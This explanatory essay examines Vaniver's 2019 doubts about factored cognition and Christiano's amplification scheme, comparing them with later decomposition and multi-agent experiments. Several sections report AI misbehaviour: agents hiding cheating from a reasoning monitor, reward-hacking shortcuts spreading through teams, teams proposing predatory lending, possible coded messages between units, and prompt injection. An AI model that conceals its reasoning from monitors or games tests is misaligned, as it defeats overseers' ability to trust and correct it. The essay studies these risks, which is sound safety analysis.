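# Vaniver's 2019 Doubts About Factored Cognition, and What Ought's Experiments Showed

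## What is factored cognition, and why did Christiano's plan depend on it?

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by repeatedly splitting it into small tasks that workers can each do without knowing the whole problem. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, had a plan for training capable and safe AI systems that assumed this can work. On August 22, 2019, a writer who goes by Vaniver examined that assumption in *Vaniver's View on Factored Cognition*, a short essay on the discussion site LessWrong. The two main complaints in Vaniver (2019) are that large problems may not fit into the short written messages that workers exchange, and that a system built this way has no reliable standard for improving how it splits problems.

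Vaniver is the username of Matthew Graves, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, according to Graves's own account in *User:Vaniver*. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* lists the essay under Graves's real name. Graves wrote it in a day at a retreat for mathematicians and programmers that ran from August 9 to 24, described in CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*. According to *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, an index of the resulting posts, all attendees had the whole of August 22 to write up their ideas. Graves's essay went up on LessWrong that evening, California time (2:54 a.m. UTC on August 23).

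### A question split into a tree

Vaniver's own example of a small question is how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737. A worker who gets this question can pass narrower ones down and wait for the answers, and whoever gets those can do the same:

- How many golf balls fit in a 737?
  - What is the volume of the cabin?
    - How long is it? (about 30 meters)
    - How wide is it? (about 3.5 meters)
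  - What is the volume of a golf ball? (about 41 cubic centimeters)
  - What share of a space do loosely poured balls fill? (about 64 percent)

The worker with the cabin question treats the cabin as a tube, asks for the two measurements and returns 290 cubic meters, without needing to know that the original question is about golf balls. The worker at the top takes 64 percent of that volume, divides it by the volume of one ball and answers "about four and a half million." Each worker in such a tree, human or machine, is a *unit*, which gets a question, may ask subquestions, and returns an answer.

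On its project page *Factored Cognition*, the non-profit Ought asks readers to imagine that they have 15 minutes for a question and can delegate to 100 very fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, the tree has about a million workers three levels down, and they do 250,000 hours of thinking. That is more than a century of full-time work, though no worker thinks for more than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a tree could do, and what it could not do at any size.

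### How Christiano's training scheme uses the tree

Christiano wanted to use the tree to produce training data. Training a model requires some signal of success, such as a score or a set of correct answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model could learn to copy human opinions, but those may be far from the best. It could learn from how real systems turned out, but each new data point takes ten years. If it is trained on a convenient substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, a strong model may learn to manipulate the users.

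Their way out is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a cycle in which a person and a model take turns improving each other's answers:

1. A person, H, receives a question and writes a subquestion. The current model, X, answers it. After several such exchanges H writes a final answer. This is the amplification step, and H together with the helpers is written Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X).
2. The developers train X to predict that final answer from the question alone. This is distillation.
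3. The improved X becomes the helper, and the cycle starts again.

At first X answers at random, so it learns only what H can answer without help. Once X can answer simple subquestions, H can use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X then learns too. Throughout training, the answers X learns from are slightly better than its own. If each unit asks *b* subquestions, *n* rounds approximate a tree of roughly *b<sup>n</sup>* units without anyone running the tree. The trained model answers directly, perhaps by a method very different from H's.

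Christiano calls the ideal limit of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH." In HCH, a person can put questions to a machine that perfectly imitates that same person. The imitated person can also consult the machine, and so on without end. Christiano proposed HCH in 2016 as the most precise definition he had of a person's considered judgment. He did not know whether practical versions would be as capable as the machine learning inside them.

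All of this depends on H being able to split questions usefully. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy of X. This is easy to satisfy at any single step, because the copies can work one after another and have no conflicting interests. Even if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, X can still learn from them. But the assumption has to hold at every level of difficulty. When H can no longer find a helpful split, the amplified system is no better than the model it is supposed to teach, and progress stops.

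The 2018 experiments did not test this assumption. They used five artificial tasks. One was to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 64 times. This task is easy to split. To find the position after 2*k* shuffles, ask for the position after *k*, then ask where an item in that position goes after *k* more. A hand-written algorithm stood in for H. With between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that algorithm per task, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on tens of millions of correct answers. So the cycle can be stable and need little expert time when a good split is known in advance. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

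They relied on an analogy to human organizations, which often outperform individuals. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, for a reason Christiano himself gave a year later, when a LessWrong reader asked whether economists had already studied the matter. He replied that institutions basically always have trusted experts, someone trusted who can follow an expert's explanation, or a way to observe how things turn out. He knew of no institution that does well without at least one of these, and he expected powerful AI to create a situation where all three are missing.

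### Ought and the test of the assumption

Ought set out to find out. *Factored Cognition* (Stuhlmüller, 2018), a talk about the state of Ought's work that May, describes the basic tool, a "cognitive workspace." A participant sees one question and can keep notes on a scratchpad, ask subquestions or reply. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different participant, and a budget limits how far the tree can grow. Nobody spends more than, say, 15 minutes on a workspace, and only questions and answers pass between workspaces. The workspaces are isolated so that nobody builds up an understanding of the problem that is missing from the written record, because a developer can only train a model on thinking that somebody has written down.

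Some objects are too big to include in a question, such as a novel when the question is about its plot. Stuhlmüller's solution is the pointer, a reference that a unit can pass on, or open in part, without reading everything it refers to. With pointers, the system can in principle run any algorithm, so if it fails on a problem, the reason is that people working in short stretches cannot come up with the right algorithm.

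The talk's examples include easy ones, such as long multiplication and rough numerical estimates, and one that Stuhlmüller considered particularly hard, solving problems from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has solved many simpler problems and formed concepts that are hard to put into words. A crowd of workers with 15 minutes each would have to replace that experience with explicit notes, and he was not sure how. He planned to test factored cognition on textbook problems, fact-checking, and the kind of puzzle that people solve in the shower after a night's sleep. The larger questions were whether it can match one person working over time on essentially all important tasks, and whether, given a large enough budget, it can go beyond every other systematic approach to solving problems. In notes added later, Stuhlmüller admitted to a "sleight of hand" in the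 examples. They split particular problems, whereas going far beyond human ability would mean specifying general procedures for learning new concepts, which seems harder to get right.

Christiano's plan needs to split up questions that are too hard for a person to answer whole, because there are no whole human answers to learn from. One reader of the talk wondered why anyone should split up a question that a person can answer whole, if the training then discards the pieces. That is a good objection for questions of that kind.

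Christiano made the public case for Ought on July 25, 2019, four weeks before Vaniver's essay. He disclosed that he was a donor and sat on its board. He argued that a machine learning system trained on a measurable objective behaves, at best, like an expert whose pay depends on that objective, so someone has to design an objective that makes experts reveal what they know, even to an employer who cannot judge the work. Ought's earlier experiments concerned factored generation, which splits up the work of producing an answer. By then Ought, which was spending about $1 million a year, had turned to factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging answers that someone else produced. Christiano's best guess at a solution might literally replace Ought's human participants with AI systems. He wanted the experiments to work at scale before such systems existed, and he expected to learn enough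 from them to revise the scheme substantially or drop it.

A week later, Ought (2019) described the same problem in everyday terms. People want help with open-ended questions, such as whether to have a certain medical procedure, but developers only know how to train models when there is a clear measure of success or feedback is easy to give.

### Capability and safety are separate questions

A tree of units might be too weak to compete with AI built in other ways, or it might be strong but unsafe. Factored cognition is mainly about the first possibility. If splitting up the work loses too much ability, developers will have good reason to use another method, and the safety of the factored system will matter little because few people will run it. This concern was important to Christiano. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a record of an interview from the same August, notes that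 he cares more than MIRI does about aligned AI being competitive with unaligned AI.

Hubinger (2020) makes the same distinction in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He judges amplification and the other proposals on whether the training objective is good and whether the trained model pursues it, and separately on the cost of training and the performance of the result. Stuhlmüller later wished he had made this distinction clearer in the talk. He wrote that factored cognition is a research question about whether and how complex thinking can be broken up, and that even if it can be, one still needs an account of how to use this to train aligned systems. Vaniver later agreed in a comment that the issue is how much capability one gives up by building from short-sighted parts.

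Christiano observed that the more guarded the person at the center of HCH is, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to serve that person's interests.

### What Vaniver believed in 2018, and what changed

Vaniver had already written up doubts about Christiano's plans in April 2018. Some concerned an earlier proposal, the approval-directed agent, which makes each small decision according to whether its overseer would approve. Vaniver objected that human moral judgment has to cover a lot, because the right decision on a small matter can depend on subtle or distant considerations. A system that applied all of that judgment to every decision would be too slow to compete, while one that used simplified approximations would miss those considerations.

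The other main doubt was about IDA, which Vaniver saw as working like a proof by induction: start from something good, take a small step known to be good, and repeat. Vaniver thought it highly unlikely that anyone could know the steps to be good. For example, an early assistant might learn from its overseer's ratings to leave distressing news out of its reports. Later models would train on the work of a team that includes this assistant, so they would all inherit the blind spot, and the overseer may never receive the report that would expose it. Much depended on corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept and assist correction. On Vaniver's reading, Christiano expected a partly corrigible system to favor a more corrigible successor. Vaniver expected the successor to be less corrigible, because a system constrained only by rules doesn't understand the corrigibility it is supposed to pass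 on.

By August 2019 Vaniver still held most of these opinions and had strengthened one of them. Moral judgment now seemed to Vaniver larger than a single human being, because it draws on what a culture has accumulated. But Vaniver had also come to think that he had misread Christiano in 2018, when he objected to the idea that small aligned parts would add up to a large aligned whole. He now took Christiano to be hoping only that the small parts would be cheap and honest. They are cheap because ten minutes of the sort of work a personal assistant does costs a few dollars, and a developer can collect many such samples without understanding how intelligence works.

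What Vaniver calls the *honesty criterion* requires each unit to use all its computation to answer the question it received, and to communicate with other units only in plain English that the operator can see. This is meant to make the system transparent and to keep out inner optimizers, which are processes that arise inside a trained system and pursue an aim of their own. Vaniver later compared it to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job, so following the official paperwork is enough to know what is going on. Units might still hide messages in code, but Vaniver expected training to discourage this, because a human in the same position would not decode the messages, and the model would score lower when its behavior was compared with the human's.

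Christiano's side may not have had this in mind. Another LessWrong user pointed out to Vaniver that IDA is usually summarized in terms of aligned models and the hope that amplification preserves their alignment. The difference is partly in how people used the word "aligned". In 2018 Vaniver had taken an aligned program to be one that its user is glad to have run. Stuhlmüller meant something closer to the honesty criterion, that all of a system's cognitive work goes into the tasks it is intended to help with. The plan is easier to believe in this weaker sense, but its success would also guarantee less, since honest answers to badly chosen questions can still lead to results the user regrets.

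The intuition that big thoughts need big contexts survived unchanged from 2018. Vaniver calls this an empirical question on which experiments can make some progress, and adds in brackets "more on that later." The essay never discusses any experiment, by Ought or anyone else, although Christiano had been recruiting participants for Ought's experiments on the same website a month before. Vaniver argues instead from examples, including the design of a car and the golf balls.

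## Can a large problem be passed along in short messages?

The essay's first complaint starts from Vaniver's view that the main reason to build advanced AI is to carry out "megaprojects" rather than projects. Working out how one protein folds is a project, and it may be a small part of a megaproject such as curing cancer, if that takes new research. A unit in a factored system has only the information it receives in writing, so a megaproject depends on *serialized state*, which is everything known about the problem so far, written out as text for another unit to use.

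Vaniver expects the system to become inefficient when the state is large, because units spend much of their effort writing it out and reading it back in. A bigger budget helps with this. Vaniver also expects the system to fail on problems whose state is too large to write out at all, and a bigger budget does not help with those.

### Many steps, small state

The complaint is about the size of the state, not the number of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a task with a small state but many steps, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Language models working alone usually manage five or six disks and fail almost every time with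 more.

In their system, a fresh call to a language model makes each move. The call receives a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the new position, which go to the next call. For each move, the system collects answers until one is three votes ahead of any other. It throws away answers that are badly formatted or very long, because these tend to come from confused reasoning.

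Voting greatly improves the chance of a run without errors. If a call is right with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of getting through *s* steps without an error is (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>−*s*</sup>, where *k* is the required lead in votes. If one call in a thousand goes wrong, the chance of a perfect run of a million steps is practically zero with a lead of one vote, about 35 percent with a lead of two, and about 99.9 percent with a lead of three. The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and made no errors.

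These units had the context they needed. They knew only the latest of the earlier moves, but that move, the strategy and the current position determine the next move, and the position of 20 disks fits in a line or two of text. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves, and say they tested execution rather than insight. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way, or for which finding the split would take too much computation. A cancer research program has no obvious equivalent of the list of disk positions.

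### The 300-page report

Vaniver's own example of a large state is a report. If an answer can be at most a page long, or as long as a person can write in ten minutes, no unit can return 300 pages of detailed instructions. A unit could combine sections from the units below it, but then nobody would have read the whole report, and the system may pass garbage upward undetected. Vaniver says this lacks "holistic oversight."

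Reading every part is not enough, because the drug dose on page 12 may contradict the dose on page 240 even if each page looks fine alone. Suppose the report has 900,000 characters and a unit can read a piece of 400 characters. Checking each piece alone takes 2,250 readings. Checking every pair of pieces for conflict takes 2,250 × 2,249 / 2 comparisons, or about 2.5 million, by units that can see two pieces at once. Finding conflicts that only show up when three pieces are side by side takes about 1.9 billion comparisons.

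Longer messages help a great deal, since there are only 44,850 pairs to compare if the pieces are whole pages. In his talk on *Factored Cognition*, Stuhlmüller said that short messages are easier to automate and reduce one class of security vulnerabilities, but he expected the right length to be at least slightly more than the sentence or two in his examples. Large numbers of comparisons didn't worry him much. He was happy with trees that required an absurd amount of computation as long as each step made sense, because a trained model would eventually replace them with an approximation that required little. For that to work, the model has to learn to replace entire branches, because automating 90 percent of the individual steps in an exponentially large tree still leaves far too many.

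### Pointers

Vaniver's essay doesn't mention the strongest reply to the report example, which was already public when he wrote. In Stuhlmüller's *Factored Cognition*, both questions and answers can contain pointers, which refer to a text without including it. The top unit can therefore return a short message that points to ten chapters, each of which points to its sections, so the reader gets all 300 pages without any single message being long.

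Pointers answer the objection about size, but they do not restore oversight of the whole, because a unit that passes on a pointer without opening it is still moving text it has not read. To catch the contradictory doses, some unit has to open pages 12 and 240 together, and another unit has to think of asking for that.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a system very close to this. It stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment. The main model, or root, receives only the input's length, a short opening passage and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code that searches the text, splits it and calls a language model on the pieces, thousands of times in a loop if necessary. The code stores the results in more variables, and the root receives only short excerpts of what the code prints.

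Most of the tests used GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as the root and the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls. On questions about a collection of 1,000 documents, between 6 and 11 million tokens (word fragments) long, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the input did not fit. An agent that repeatedly summarized what it had read got 70.5 percent. The root with its external store got 88 percent without calling any other model, and 91.3 percent with one level of calls. These questions depend on a few documents among many, so being able to open the right ones is nearly enough to answer them.

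Another of their tests resembles the pairwise check of the report. The model must list all pairs of entries in a dataset that meet some condition, so nearly every pair matters. GPT-5 can read the whole 32,000-token input at once, but on its own it scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 with the external store, 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three levels. This goes against the intuition that big thoughts need big contexts, since the system did far better working on pieces than GPT-5 did reading everything at once.

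But the task defines in advance which pairs count. Once a model has labeled each entry, a few lines of ordinary code can compare all the pairs with very little computation. The same method would catch contradictory doses in the report if someone had thought to extract every dose into a table, but it would not catch a conflict between two lines of reasoning that nobody had thought to compare. The root also had an advantage over one of Ought's 15-minute workers because it stayed with the problem throughout and still had the code it had written.

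Deep trees are still a weak point. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the pairs score was 23.1 with one level of calls and slightly lower with two or three. Extra levels raised the model's score on the document questions from 44.7 percent with one level to 68.7 with three, but hurt its performance on average, which Zhang and colleagues blame on coding errors that spread to the calls below. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the work with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls raised accuracy on complex tasks, but a second level lowered it. The extra calls could also be very slow, and in one comparison the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Christiano's scheme has to gain from many levels, but in these tests even a second or third level helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

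These systems had more trouble working out which parts belong together than handling the parts. Zhang and colleagues also tried long reasoning problems made of interdependent subproblems, using the later model GPT-5.2. The recursive system solved 50.6 percent of them, while the model alone solved 38.7 percent. But its score fell from 26 to 5.6 percent in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11 percent in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, these scores rose to 32 and 46 percent. The model could evidently solve many of the pieces, but without the hints it often failed to split the problem into pieces it could solve.

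### Designing a car in a tree

Vaniver's next point is that in a tree, a unit communicates only with the units directly above and below it. Two units in different branches may unknowingly do the same work, and they can't share what they find. Someone designing a car may first consider each part separately, then change it after learning what the other parts require. For example, a heavier battery needs stronger brakes, which may need bigger wheels. Vaniver thinks this sketching and refining would be quite difficult in a factored system, even though it involves splitting the problem into parts.

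The unit at the top can collect a first design for each part, notice that the battery has become heavier, and ask the brake question again with the new weight, but only if it knows that the battery's weight affects the brakes. Some repeated work can also be avoided. Stuhlmüller proposed that the system reuse an earlier unit's action whenever a new unit would see exactly what the earlier one saw. This handles identical questions, but not the same question in different words.

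An engineer with experience of many design teams made a more pessimistic case in an online discussion in 2022. The engineer agreed that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their understandings of the task overlap heavily. If 100 people each spent a tenth of the time, the engineer argued, the project would collapse because nobody would understand it well enough to split it sensibly or do their own part. In a previous job, the engineer had sketched algorithms and reviewed the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, despite not being the best person for any of these tasks. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, which someone who knows only about the laser will not see.

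This argument is stronger than the one about message length, because pointers do not solve the problem it raises. The laser specialist could open the file on the algorithm at any time but has no reason to. However, units that are copies of one model share all their general knowledge, and developers can train the model once in a common way of working instead of teaching each member of a team. A single unit might know as much about algorithms as about lasers, but it would still not know what another copy had just found out.

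*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. An agent here is a language model that uses tools over many steps. In some teams, the members reported only to a coordinator, as in one level of a tree. In others, all members could exchange messages without a coordinator. The table gives the single agent's average success rate on five of the six tasks, and how much higher or lower each kind of team scored.

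| Task | Single agent | Team with coordinator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Teams did best on tasks that divided naturally into separate parts. In the financial task, one agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. Teams did worst in Minecraft, a building game, where each step depends on the one before. Peer teams beat coordinated teams on three of the five tasks, which gives some support to Vaniver's preference for sideways communication. But peer teams also duplicated more work, with more than one agent working on about 50 percent of subtasks, compared with about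 41 percent in coordinated teams.

Kim and colleagues explain the losses in terms much like Vaniver's: a single agent keeps the whole history in view, while a team has to compress it into messages. But their own Minecraft example suggests that the team wasted effort on messages, not that any agent lacked context. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although all of them could see the inventory. The comparison also held the total budget fixed, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone, whereas Christiano's plan allows a tree to use a far larger budget than one worker would. The Minecraft losses are therefore good evidence that splitting up sequential work is inefficient, but not that the state was too large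 to pass on.

Coordination also takes more work as a team grows, and Ought's imaginary tree had a million workers. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications together, token use per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose again.

### Shared memory and Maxwell's notes

Vaniver considers a partial solution, a shared memory that every unit can read and change. The battery designer could record the new weight there, and the brake designer would find it. This turns the tree into a graph, in which information can travel between branches. But it also weakens the honesty criterion, because a unit can now do more than answer its question. It can also leave something in the memory that changes what other units do.

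Part of this problem is avoidable. In Stuhlmüller's design, the workspaces that units see are fixed records, so a unit can read another's work through a pointer but cannot alter it. Zhang and colleagues' system has a memory that changes, but with one level of calls, only the root writes to it, and the models it calls just return text. Vaniver wanted the shared memory so that the brake designer could learn about the new weight without asking, and neither system makes that possible.

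Vaniver suspects that most human reasoning needs such a memory, and cites James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist who worked out the theory of electromagnetism, as an example. According to the essay, Maxwell lost most of his memory with age and became much less productive, and factored cognition would not even allow the notes he used to compensate. Vaniver probably confused Maxwell, who died at 48, with Michael Faraday, whose experiments Maxwell built on and who did suffer from serious memory loss. The remark about notes is also too strong, since Ought's workers had a scratchpad and could pass on what they wrote.

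Whether notes can replace memory is a harder question, and Stuhlmüller's textbook example tests it better than the Maxwell example does. He tentatively planned to translate the relevant chapters into explicit statements of what each term and proposition means, so that later units could ask whether one follows from another. He admitted that this resembled early AI programs whose designers tried to write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, an approach he said had failed. His main reason to expect better results was that a tree could use exponentially more computation, because nobody would have to run all of it.

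## Can such a system learn better ways to split problems, and stay safe while it does?

In Stuhlmüller's textbook plan, the tree has to find good methods for using its notes, since people can't supply every method in advance. It could stick to ways of thinking that its designers know to be safe, or develop new ones, which is riskier. Vaniver does not see how a factored system could be both general and safe.

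Vaniver thinks that even if every unit meets the honesty criterion, an inner optimizer could arise "not within units, but within assemblages of units." When a LessWrong commenter asked how that could happen unless a unit higher in the tree started it, Vaniver replied that he did imagine a higher unit starting it. One tree of people might carry out a particular search, while another might search over search methods. The second could be more capable because it can improve itself, but it might also end up running a process with the wrong aim.

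With pointers, a tree can in principle run any algorithm, including one with aims that nobody chose. Suppose a unit near the top asks for the estimation method that scores best on a set of test questions, and other units propose methods, test them, and compare the scores. After thousands of rounds, the winner may be a long procedure that scores well because it recognizes the test questions, but does something else on other questions. This can happen even if every unit honestly answers the question it receives. The operator can read every message, but no single message has to reveal the purpose of the whole procedure.

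If such a search can be started only by a higher unit, designers could train units not to start one. But "What is the best way to do this?" is an ordinary question, and a tree can't improve its methods unless its units ask it. Vaniver concludes that much depends on the "Overseer's Manual," the instructions for the people whose work the units learn to imitate, and on how well those people are trained.

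### Honest units and badly behaved groups

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that isolation keeps units honest. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of getting an Anthropic language model to reason in writing. In one, the model thought step by step before answering. In another, it wrote subquestions and then answered each in a separate context that didn't include the original question.

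The researchers then added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, but by only 9.2 points with separate contexts. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, even when it gave the suggested answer. When the model wrote subquestions but answered them all in one context, accuracy fell by 29.1 points, so the protection came from the isolation and not from the question format. Without the misleading remark, though, the model did worse with separate contexts, getting 81.8 percent of questions right compared with 86 percent with step-by-step reasoning.

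That experiment changed only the model's prompts, but training can give a model an incentive to hide things. Vaniver's argument that training discourages coded messages works only if training compares the model with a human. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded coding agents for results. A monitor could catch cheating by reading the agents' written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward and optimized heavily for it, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

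A group can also behave worse than its members without any inner optimizer. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics in every task. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending. A team running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically.

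In the software tasks, the agents solved separate subproblems and none kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system, which is close to how a factored system works by design. The gap was much smaller in the consulting tasks with the later model Claude Opus 4.5, so splitting up the work doesn't always have this effect.

Vaid's own experiments gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by writing code the instructions forbade. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) that then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated.

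This was a failure of the group, in which agents copied a shortcut for passing a test that was already part of their task. There is no sign that the group was running a search of its own, so this is not the inner optimizer Vaniver had in mind. Not every model copied the shortcut. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The results are a better argument against shared memory than against a strict tree, in which units can't see their neighbors' work. That isolation makes it hard to design a car, but it helps keep cheating from spreading. Vaid also gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent and 32 percent.

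### How would the system know that a split is good?

Vaniver's other argument is about one way to improve the system, which is to ask it whether X was a good way to split question Y and use the answer as a training signal. Vaniver calls this one of the core reasons to think the approach could work, but expects this training to fail or to preserve dangerous blind spots. Someone could find out how many golf balls fit in a 737, but it is much harder to find out which way of thinking gives the best estimates of such things.

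The essay's example of a method is to multiply the plane's length, width and height and divide by the volume of a ball. A short version of the 737 has a cabin 24 meters long, 3.5 meters wide and 2.2 meters high. Its volume is 184.8 cubic meters, and a ball's is 40.7 cubic centimeters, so the method gives about 4.5 million balls. But packed balls fill only 64 percent of the space, so about 2.9 million would fit. The wrong answer looks plausible because a longer 737 would hold about 4.5 million.

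Vaniver lists three ways to judge the method:

- **Compare it with what you would do.** A master artist can watch a novice's brushstrokes and point out the questionable ones. But a judge who also forgets about packing will get 4.5 million too, and approve.
- **Check it against principles.** Mathematicians check a proof by making sure that each step follows the rules. Here every step passes, because the multiplication and division are correct. The mistake is a question that nobody asked.
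- **Search widely and compare.** If some of the other methods allow for packing, the judge will notice that they give a lower number. But the space of possible methods is enormous, and the comparison doesn't show which number is right. If most methods forget packing, the correct one will look like the mistake.

Vaniver sees a tradeoff between exploring this space, which takes a lot of resources, and rubber-stamping, where the system judges its own way of thinking by that same way of thinking. Filling the cabin and counting the balls would avoid both, and would show that the estimate was 56 percent too high. But that would test only one answer, and the system needs results for many questions to learn whether a way of splitting them is good in general. The questions Christiano cares about often have no result that anyone can check in time.

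### Who gets the credit?

Even with a reliable count, the system has to work out which units to correct. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has the same difficulty, called the credit assignment problem. Many actions come before a reward, and only some of them help to earn it.

In the golf-ball tree, the units that measured the cabin and the ball were both right, and the unit at the top was wrong because it never asked about packing. If training penalizes all three, it may make the two correct ones worse. Training can also reward mistakes that cancel out. If the cabin unit had underestimated the cabin's volume by 36 percent, the final answer would have been correct, and both mistakes would have been rewarded.

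Some methods also work only if all the units follow the same one. To account for the gaps between balls, the top unit can multiply by 64 percent at the end, or the ball unit can report that each ball takes up 63.6 cubic centimeters, gaps included. Either way the answer is 2.9 million. But if both units make the correction, the answer is 1.9 million, and if neither does, it is 4.5 million. Vaniver thought gradient descent would avoid this problem, because it changes a model in small steps rather than jumping between strategies. He considered it an open question whether future systems would still learn that way.

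The system can deliberately try a new strategy only if the whole branch adopts it. The top unit could describe the strategy in its questions, but then the units below would have to follow advice contained in questions. Vaniver calls this a "tremendous security hole," since anyone who could influence the text of a question could change how the units think. AI agents now have a similar problem, called prompt injection, when they read web pages or emails with hidden instructions. Vaniver would rather create a new hypothetical agent with the strategy built in, but such a sudden change could break safety guarantees that depend on gradual change.

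### Christiano's answer: a stronger overseer

Vaniver calls the standard that steers a system's updates its "grounding," and finds no satisfying one for factored cognition. Testing updates by their results takes so much data and computation that the system may not be able to compete. With any other standard, the system may drift in a strange direction and never recover. After a major change in how it thinks, earlier versions may no longer understand it well enough to oversee it. The new version would then be judging itself with reasoning that may already be corrupted.

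In Christiano's scheme, the overseer is a person working with several copies of the model, and Christiano and colleagues expect them together to be "modestly smarter" than one copy at every point in training. One copy may forget about packing, but a person with ten copies can tell one of them to look for anything the method leaves out. This is a good answer to mistakes that more thought would reveal, but it is less convincing when the person and all the copies share a blind spot, because nobody will think to ask the right question. The person's part may also shrink, since Christiano and colleagues suggest that a very sophisticated model might choose the subquestions too.

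"Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts" compares amplification to the method behind AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Both systems learn from a stronger version of themselves, which in AlphaZero's case searches through possible moves before choosing one. But AlphaZero also has an outside standard, because it wins or loses games. The only standard in amplification is the way the person splits questions and combines the answers.

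The 2018 experiments could not show whether that is enough, because the hand-written algorithm supplied every split. A second model learned to imitate those splits, and nothing rewarded finding better ones. The results do give some support to the claim about the overseer, since the amplified system was always more accurate on the shuffling task than the model learning from it. But at each level of difficulty, the system was slightly less accurate than the model was at the next easier level, because it needed several correct answers at once.

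A LessWrong discussion of Christiano's plan raised another problem. If a line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment and earn a high score, training will favor it, even if the model isn't trying to exploit the flaw. One defender of the plan replied that training changes models slowly, so there should always be an earlier model that can oversee the current one with help. The critic answered that people sometimes make sudden leaps when they improve things, and future learning algorithms might do the same. Vaniver has the same fear about major changes in how a system thinks. The danger is greater when the overseer's judgment serves as a reward, as it would under factored evaluation, than when the model imitates the overseer's answers.

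### Training a coordinator on results

Some developers now train coordinators by testing results, which Vaniver thought would be too expensive. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that uses reinforcement learning to learn when to split a task and what to delegate. The coordinator creates subagents, gives them subtasks to do in parallel, and combines their results.

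The Kimi Team's report points out that a final answer can be correct even if some subagents did badly, or wrong even if some did well. The team deals with this credit assignment problem by training only the coordinator and keeping the subagents fixed as copies of earlier versions of the model. The coordinator can then learn to adjust for how the subagents tend to answer, such as whether the ball unit in the golf-ball example includes the gaps. But the subagents don't learn from the result, so the two levels can't develop a new strategy together.

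The reward has three parts:

r = λ<sub>1</sub> r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> r<sub>finish</sub> + r<sub>perf</sub>

Here r<sub>perf</sub> measures how well the system did the whole task. The coordinator also gets r<sub>parallel</sub> for creating subagents, because otherwise it may learn to do everything alone. But if this reward is too large, the coordinator can create many subagents without splitting the task usefully, which the Kimi Team calls "spurious parallelism." To prevent that, r<sub>finish</sub> rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on r<sub>perf</sub>.

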